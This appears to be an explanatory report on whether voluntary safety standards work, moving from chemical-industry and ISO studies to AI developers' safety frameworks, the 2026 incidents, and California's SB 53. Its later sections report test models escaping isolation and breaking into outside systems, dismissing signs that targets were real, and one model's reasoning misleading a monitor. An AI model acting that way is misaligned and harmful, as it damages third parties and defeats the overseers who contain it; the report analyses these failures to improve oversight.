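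The slides also estimate members' rate without the programme for accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes, and put it at 6.70 per 100 plants. These accidents are a subset of all accidents, so their rate can't exceed the overall rate, which a separately fitted model puts at 4.31. The mismatch shows how imprecise such estimates are when they rest on only 304 accidents. The result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. The smaller estimate of 0.66 seems safer.

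If membership did reduce accidents but not pollution, the companies' own interests may explain why. A company pays for an accident through compensation claims and insurance, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents cheaply by paying attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention, since chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and those from leading firms pressed laggards at regional meetings. Reducing emissions often takes expensive new equipment, and a company gains little from cutting pollutants that no law restricts. Joining a voluntary programme can lead a company to do what already benefits it, but may not be enough to make it bear a large cost for its neighbours.

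### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association decided that independent auditors should certify every member. Certification became compulsory in 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. In the programme's earlier checks, staff from other chemical companies reviewed a member's systems but did not identify breaches of regulations.

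The new auditors checked management systems but did not set a limit on emissions. Members could choose between Responsible Care's own management system and a version combined with ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*).

Two later studies compared how members and other chemical firms changed after the new rule. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the number or severity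 of accidents.

A finding of no significant effect doesn't prove that certification did nothing, particularly for rare events. Suppose 300 certified plants would otherwise have 1.6 accidents per 100 plants a year, or about 29 over six years. If certification prevented a quarter of them, there would be about 22, but chance alone could easily move the total by five or more in either direction, so a study could miss a real improvement.

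Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13 per cent of what Responsible Care asked of its members in 1988 to covering 75 per cent by 2002. Non-members had to do most of the same things by then, so certification could add less. This may also be why the earlier fall in accidents did not continue. When Li and colleagues applied a model similar to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant benefit from membership.

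### Certified factories and workplaces

The evidence is more encouraging for management-system standards that individual firms choose to adopt. ISO 9001 covers quality management, ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and OHSAS 18001 (since replaced by ISO 45001) covers health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they let an organisation set its own targets.

Two studies of ISO 14001 used large samples of US facilities. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) looked at emissions, and *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) looked at whether certified facilities obeyed environmental law. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) studied makers of vehicles and other transport equipment.

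*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) tracked injuries at firms that adopted the quality management standard ISO 9001. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) and *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined the health and safety standard OHSAS 18001.

| Study | Sample and comparison | Result | Main weakness |
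|---|---|---|---|
| *Covenants with weak swords* | Over 3,000 large sources of air pollution, certified and not | Certified facilities cut emissions more | Facilities that already planned cuts may have been keener to certify |
| Potoski and Prakash, on ISO 14001 and the law | About 3,700 facilities, certified and not | Certified facilities obeyed regulations better | A facility can obey the law and still pollute heavily |
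| Nemati and colleagues, on ISO 14001 | US transport-equipment plants, certified and not | Toxic releases may fall at large firms | One industry, and no general result for small firms |
| Levine and Toffel, on ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 Californian firms, adopters matched with non-adopters | Injury rates fell slightly, total injury costs did not | ISO 9001 is about quality, so any effect on safety is indirect |
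| Lo and colleagues, on OHSAS 18001 | 211 certified US manufacturers, against their expected performance | Safety, productivity and profits improved | Only firms listed on the stock market |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, on OHSAS 18001 | US workplaces, certified and not | About 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses | Employers keep the injury records themselves |

Findings on ISO 14001 are mixed. Vidovic and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Andrew King and others, which found that certification was a sign to outsiders that a facility was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions. Another study found that early adopters did better than later ones. This would make sense if the first firms to certify were the most committed and others followed mainly because customers asked for a certificate.

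The study by Viswanathan and colleagues is probably the most relevant to safety because it measured injuries directly. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how the researchers combined unpublished records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. An employer that wants to keep its certificate might under-record injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit of certification. But a good management system can also lead staff to report injuries they used to ignore, which would make the benefit look smaller.

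Lo and colleagues found larger gains at firms whose operations were complex or tightly coupled, where a fault in one part quickly affects the next. AI development has some of these features, so a disciplined process might be especially useful there. However, the study measured ordinary workplace safety and business performance, not harm to people outside the firm.

### Safer firms or safer practice

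Certified firms may have better safety records because safer firms choose certification or because certification makes firms safer. Viswanathan and colleagues found both effects. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports the finding that certification attracts safer organisations, while BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* emphasises the 20 per cent improvement. Both companies sell certification, so they have an interest in telling customers about the study.

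An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Before certification, one group of factories has 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and another has 5. The first group gets certified and its rate falls by 20 per cent to 3.2, while the other group's rate stays at 5. The gap is now 1.8, of which 1.0 was there from the start and 0.8 came from certification.

A buyer who wants a safe supplier can rely on the whole gap of 1.8, because the certified factories are safer, whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification can expect only the 0.8, because the rest of the gap comes from safer factories being more likely to volunteer. It might get less, because firms forced to certify may put less effort into it.

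Membership schemes can also attract poor performers. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than comparable firms, so a buyer who chose suppliers by membership would have picked dirtier ones on average. Membership offered publicity and required little proof, which made it attractive to firms with something to hide. A standard is more likely to attract good performers if bad ones find it hard or expensive to meet.

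### Why a policy can leave results unchanged

Decades before anyone certified an AI company, sociologists explained how an organisation's practice can differ from its policy. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt departments, plans and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy, funding and protection from criticism, whether or not they help with the work.

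The procedures may get in the way of daily tasks or conflict with one another, but the organisation loses legitimacy if it drops them. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations solve this by decoupling the procedures from the work. They keep the procedures on paper, let staff use their own judgement and avoid inspecting the results too closely. Nobody has to lie, since managers and outsiders can keep assuming in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

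Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished policies that nobody carries out from practices that people carry out faithfully without producing the intended result. They argued that these ineffective practices are becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations follow their policies. Organisations then find it harder to leave a policy unused, but they can satisfy the demand with activity that achieves little.

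Responsible Care fits this account reasonably well. In its first decade a company could adopt the codes and ignore them, as the unanswered telephone questions suggest. Certification made that harder, because an auditor checked that the management system existed. But a company with a working system could still set modest targets for emissions, and certification had no average effect on them. Another possible explanation is that the law had caught up with the codes by then.

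*Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) provides more direct evidence by comparing certified plants with one another. All the plants held the same ISO 14001 certificate, but some had built the standard into their daily work and others had implemented it only superficially. The plants that implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance. Such differences would help to explain why studies of certified plants as a group disagree, since the average depends on the mix of thorough and superficial plants in the sample. An outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell the two kinds of plant apart.

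### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. The factories used to choose their auditors and pay them directly, as AI developers do with certifiers. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. The two-year study covered 473 plants, and a lottery decided which ones would switch to the new arrangement.

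The researchers made several changes for the chosen plants:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant couldn't reward a good report.
- Independent staff repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit, to check the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. Their reports showed 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly through cuts at the worst polluters.

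Because a lottery decided which plants switched, the two groups should have been alike at the start. The trial therefore avoids the self-selection that affects every study of Responsible Care and ISO certification. Its main weakness is that the researchers made all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. One of them, random assignment, might achieve little if nobody checked the readings.

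Two features of Gujarat's system probably helped. The auditors measured pollution against a fixed legal limit, so an independent person could repeat a reading to check it. The regulator could also punish plants for breaking the limit, so an honest report of a violation could lead to a penalty. If auditors had only checked that each plant had a pollution policy, more honest reports might not have reduced emissions.

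### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble chemical companies most closely in their incentives. The members of Responsible Care wrote their own targets, assessed themselves and faced no real penalty, and AI developers do much the same under their safety frameworks. AI developers also share a reputation, since a serious accident at one company could bring public anger or new rules for all of them. The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that companies in this position will readily set up a common programme, and that they will follow it best where doing so protects them from losses of their own.

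An AI developer has reason to stop its assistant from insulting customers or leaking their data, because those failures would lose it sales. It has less reason to delay a profitable model over a small chance of severe harm to strangers, because it would never have to pay for most of that harm. On this reasoning, voluntary standards should do more for everyday reliability than for the gravest risks, though nobody has yet tested this for AI.

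Having only a few leading AI developers is an advantage over the chemical industry, which had well over a thousand firms. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which other research credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, who could watch each other closely. But regulation also limited competition among nuclear operators, and a government regulator backed the institute. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI developers compete fiercely, so their small number alone may not produce the same discipline.

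The small number of AI developers is a serious obstacle for researchers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no firms outside it for comparison. AI is close to this position, since most of the leading American developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and several hold the same certificate.

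Rare harms make the problem worse. The accident study covered 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year) and still gave imprecise results. Ten AI developers would take almost 2,400 years to supply as many observations. Researchers could count models or products instead, but those from one company are not independent, because they share staff and methods. A study that waited for enough catastrophes to compare companies would come far too late.

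AI products also change faster than factories do. A chemical plant often makes similar products with similar equipment for years, so its emissions in one year are a fair guide to the next year's. An AI developer may replace its main model several times before an auditor renews its certificate. If users complain less about the new model, the reason could be a better process, a more capable model or a different set of users.

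The largest gap is that AI developers have no agreed measure of outcomes. The chemical studies were possible because a law made every large plant report the same emissions in the same units. King and Lenox still had to decide how to weight different poisons and adjust for plant size. AI developers have no common unit of harm and no duty to publish yearly totals. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders", and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

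Regulators could close part of this gap for the more common harms. They could define a few types of incident, such as a data leak or a successful scam that used an AI product, and require developers to report them along with how much people used the product. Researchers could then compare rates before and after a company adopted a standard. Companies would need to start reporting before most of them adopted the standard, as chemical plants did before Responsible Care began.

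## What published frameworks and incidents reveal about safety

Outsiders have no yearly figures on the harm that AI products cause, so they have to rely mostly on companies' safety frameworks and the reports companies publish after something goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These reports let readers compare what the companies had promised with what happened.

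### Scoring twelve frameworks

In a study at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework could earn up to 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four areas that count equally towards the total.

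Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8.

| Area | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
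| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written for each criterion. That score, 54 per cent, is three times the median, so a typical company could greatly improve its framework by copying its competitors.

The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI developers could copy these arrangements if they wanted to. Even the combined framework reaches only 39 per cent in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

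Companies other than the five that the researchers considered most advanced (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading developers may have something to learn from them. But a company with less capable models also faces less pressure to carry out its commitments, so it can make ambitious promises more easily.

### What the frameworks leave open

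A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as the probability of a given amount of harm. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the 12 companies had stated its tolerance this way, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining one. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't give the probability it would accept.

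The frameworks give no acceptable probability of severe harm, so two developers could publish identical promises to prevent it while accepting very different risks. If one would accept a 1 in 100 chance each year and the other 1 in 10,000, then over ten years the first accepts a risk of about 10 per cent and the second about 0.1 per cent. The companies were just as vague about safeguards. None promised a measurable result, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to get round a model's refusals below 1 per cent.

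Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version of its framework says only that xAI "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind changed a statement that it "will" update its arguments for a model's safety to say that it "may" do so if it thinks an update is necessary.

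Stelling and colleagues accept that companies can have good reasons for such wording. When nobody knows which safeguards will work, a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong one. But outsiders can't predict what a company with so much discretion will do.

Few companies said who inside the firm would check its work. Seven of the 12 companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, scored zero for involving an internal auditor, an employee who doesn't report to the people whose work they examine. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 per cent, because it places its framework under the company's independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would assess the AI risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

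### How far to trust the scores

The study covers written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although the company had promised in its framework to share them. Their method also doesn't measure whether a provision is good, so a company earns marks for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything.

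SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this and publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check G42's. Three of the six authors also helped write the model framework that the criteria come from, so a company that shares SaferAI's view of good risk management will tend to score well.

Other raters score the same companies differently. Meta received 21 per cent here and Google DeepMind 20, but the website AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

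Anthropic's score, the highest, is already out of date because it is based on a version of the company's policy that was replaced in February 2026. The researchers did rescore xAI and Google DeepMind when those companies revised their frameworks during the study. OpenAI's score, the second highest, may soon be out of date too because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

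### What failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of Hugging Face and of OpenAI's own research systems. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and four days later OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible.

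Isolation was only one of the safeguards that failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using unapproved channels and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know about the channels or understand what they meant.

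Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had ever monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI had some security monitoring, since an alert on 19 July started the investigation, but the attack on Hugging Face was already public by then.

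OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. Neither firm noticed until Anthropic's search in July.

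Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and changed its explanation. At first it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A company's first account of an incident can therefore change, even when the company volunteers it.

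Outside reviewers have checked only part of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of OpenAI's incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and the alert on 19 July fall outside that week, so readers have only the company's account of how it handled them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for a broader investigation, which runs for an initial eight weeks. METR can interview staff and read records from outside the period of the incidents.

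### Whether any rule covered the failed safeguards

Company frameworks include security measures, but Stelling and colleagues describe these mainly as ways to stop outsiders from stealing a model. The safeguard that failed in 2026 was meant to contain a model. Strong isolation can serve both purposes, but a company could protect its models well against theft and still test them in an environment they can get out of.

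OpenAI said in its August post that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, and that it would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It did not say whether anyone had broken a rule in the framework, but the need for a broader approach suggests a gap in the rules more than a breach of them. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a promise about release decisions would not have covered it.

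Outsiders can learn little about a developer's safety problems from its published framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and EU law. That month, its agents were already reaching the internet without permission. Even if every statement in the framework was accurate, a reader would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

Anthropic's case is closer to a broken rule. Everyone involved intended the exercises to have no internet access, but they did have it, and nobody had checked. This is a simple example of decoupling. However, Anthropic did not say in its July or August posts whether its Responsible Scaling Policy required anyone to check a partner's test environment.

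Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't settle the matter either. One of the standard's nine control areas covers third-party relationships, so an auditor could have asked how Anthropic supervised Irregular. But Anthropic writes its own supervision procedure, so it could have passed the audit by following a weak one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains more directly that the company's large effort to strengthen its security, started in April, had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company had generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the tests were over.

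### What the companies changed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and several weeks without the riskier training tasks |
| Isolation | Stronger barriers around any code that a model writes | No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation |
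| Monitoring | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A detector that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person |
| Tests | More evaluations of how models behave, throughout training | New tests before release, modelled on the incidents |
| Written rules | A new version of the Preparedness Framework, in preparation | A list of practices for every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards |

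Some of the new rules are far more specific than the frameworks. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts staff from three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An outsider with access to the alert records could check whether staff follow this rule. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

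It is unclear how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The company had also found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which would have called for stronger protection anyway.

Anthropic's list is a new developer-written standard, this time for the people who test its models. Testers must tell the model what it may attack, confirm that the task has a solution and watch the run as it happens. These are sensible precautions, and Anthropic applies them to its own tests too. But they also let the company set conditions for those who examine it, and other developers could set different ones. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security firm's advisers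 say that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

### Whether the scores predicted the failures

The two companies with the best-scoring frameworks were also the ones whose models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies build some of the most capable models and test them on hacking, and both searched their records for problems. A company that did none of these things would have had little to report, so the incidents don't show that a better framework makes a company less safe.

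Some of the weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues identified resemble what went wrong. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and had no intended solution within bounds.

However, the frameworks had a median score of 18 per cent and were weak almost everywhere, so nearly any accident would have matched some low score. To show that the scores predict failures, researchers would have to name the likely failures in advance and then see which companies had them.

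### Why a count of incidents cannot rank companies

By the companies' own counts, Anthropic had four incidents and OpenAI had one. But OpenAI's incident involved many agents over several days, and they broke into both Hugging Face and an application on another company's cloud service. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven test runs, four of which attacked the same target. That count excludes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model. Depending on how an incident is defined, Anthropic's total could be four, five, seven or more.

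A rate would be better than a count, but the rate depends on what the company divides by. Anthropic first reported six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 4.3 per 100,000. Its later search found seven such runs in roughly 481 million records, or about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although it includes the same events plus one more. Most of the added records came from work in which a model was unlikely to attack anything. A fair comparison between companies would need to divide by the number of runs in which a model had both the task and the means to break into something.

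Even a fair rate includes only the incidents a company finds. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic hadn't searched, the public count of incidents in its own tests might still be zero.

Suppose two invented developers, Eastley and Farrow, each run 100,000 similar tests a year. At each developer, a model reaches an outside system in 20 of those tests. Eastley reviews its records carefully and detects 80 per cent of these incidents, while Farrow detects 20 per cent. Both publish everything they find. Eastley reports 16 incidents and Farrow reports 4, so Eastley looks four times as dangerous although the two are equally safe.

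The next year, Farrow halves its true number of incidents to 10 and improves its reviews until it also detects 80 per cent of them. It now reports 8 incidents, so a newspaper could accurately write that its reported incidents had doubled, even though the company had become twice as safe. If customers or regulators punished Farrow for the increase, its managers would learn to look less closely for incidents.

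The number of incidents that a company publishes is the product of four things:

published incidents = test runs × true incident rate × share detected × share disclosed

Readers usually see only the published number, but they need the other three figures to work out the true rate.

A company can estimate the share of incidents it detects by hiding staged ones among its records. If Eastley's reviewers found 40 of 50 staged incidents, the company could divide the 16 real incidents they found by 0.8 and estimate a true total of 20. Farrow's reviewers would find about 10 of the 50 in the first year, so dividing their 4 real incidents by 0.2 would also give an estimate of 20.

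The correction is rough when the numbers are small. If 20 incidents occur and Farrow has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each, it will usually find between 1 and 7, which gives estimates from 5 to 35. The correction also depends on the staged cases being as hard to spot as the real ones.

Anthropic's later search provides a little evidence of this kind, because it found all four known incidents again. But a search that catches only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like before it searched. It used Claude to review the records that the first scan flagged, and if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, searching more records with it won't help much.

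### Which published facts would be informative

Readers learn more from measured outcomes than from a promise or a bare count, if the company also reports how many runs the outcomes come from and how it searched them. For example, OpenAI could publish the number of critical alerts its monitoring raised each month and the share for which staff ruled out a problem or paused the work within 30 minutes. Those figures would show whether staff follow the 30-minute rule, but not whether the monitoring misses problems.

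Reports of failed tests are informative because a company has little reason to invent failures. Anthropic reported that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the incident involving its model Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. The report shows that the system has a particular weakness and that Anthropic tests its safeguards against real cases.

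The exceptions a company makes to its own rules show how it acts when those rules are inconvenient. Anthropic disclosed that its automated checks had flagged some faulty training tasks, but staff had wrongly dismissed the warnings and left the tasks in use. If a company published how often staff overrule warnings or waive required reviews, and how often those decisions turn out to be wrong, outsiders could see how firmly it applies its rules. A framework with no reported exceptions would deserve some suspicion, since staff may be making exceptions without recording them.

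Corrective actions are most useful when the company repeats the test that failed. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is an improvement but shows that the problem remains. Anthropic warns that the result may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

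Anthropic chose which of these facts to publish, and another company could choose only flattering ones. A developer can reduce doubts about selective reporting by announcing in advance which figures it will report, then reporting them on schedule whether or not they have improved.

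## Who checks that practice matches the standard

A company that announces in advance which figures it will publish can still leave out the bad ones unless somebody has the power to check. By the end of 2026, public authorities in California and the EU had some such power, and California and Illinois had passed laws that will regulate or require outside auditors later in the decade. The schemes differ most in whether the checker compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, an outside standard or the law.

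### California's rule against breaking one's own framework

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as relying on transparency and reporting instead of direct rules about how companies operate. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it at least once a year.

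According to CalMatters' *SB 53*, the framework must also describe the company's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The company can still choose which standards to follow, but it must obey whatever it writes in the framework. If Brindle, the hypothetical developer, writes that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 in full, it risks a fine whenever it departs from the standard. But if it writes only that it "takes relevant standards into account", almost nothing it does could count as a breach.

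California's Attorney General enforces the law. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that private citizens can't sue for breaches. For a company just above the revenue limit, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The state learns what happens inside a company mainly from the company's own reports and from employees, whom the law protects if they disclose a catastrophic risk. Companies send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Outsiders can also compare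 a company's published framework with its published model reports, as a watchdog group did in February 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by deploying the model without safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both the allegation and OpenAI's denial in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

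The missing safeguards were against misalignment, which here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires them, without further condition, for any model with High cyber capability that the company's own staff use on a large scale. The neighbouring column, which describes the danger, adds the condition of long-range autonomy. A model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" this ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

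OpenAI says this condition also applies to the safeguards. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, according to indirect tests and internal experts' judgement.

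Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the framework's wording. A second table in the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards under the heading of long-range autonomy, but it requires the report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any area and doesn't repeat the condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since the description of the danger gives a reason to worry mainly about autonomous models.

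Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. The evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI's cyber exercises suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers at CAISI saw the model make progress over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security firm Irregular that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

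OpenAI handled uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed as a precaution that it did. It could not measure autonomy well either, but it concluded that the safeguards for autonomous models did not apply.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for the safeguards report that the framework requires in such cases. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's monitoring did not meet the framework's requirements by the company's own account.

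The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed. To win such a case, the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke its own rule, though the company also interpreted that rule, chose the tests and judged the results. Nolan also reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thinks a breach would be particularly embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. A company chooses its own safety plan and can change it as needed.

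### What California did after the Hugging Face attack

Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused neither. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing.

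The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. On 16 November Bonta sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. News reports of the suit do not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

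California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are right and both counts cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI disclosed no more than a third of them. Nobody outside the company could have learned this from its published reports.

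Investigators with legal powers may also struggle to get answers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. According to Bonta's office, OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet tested either side's account.

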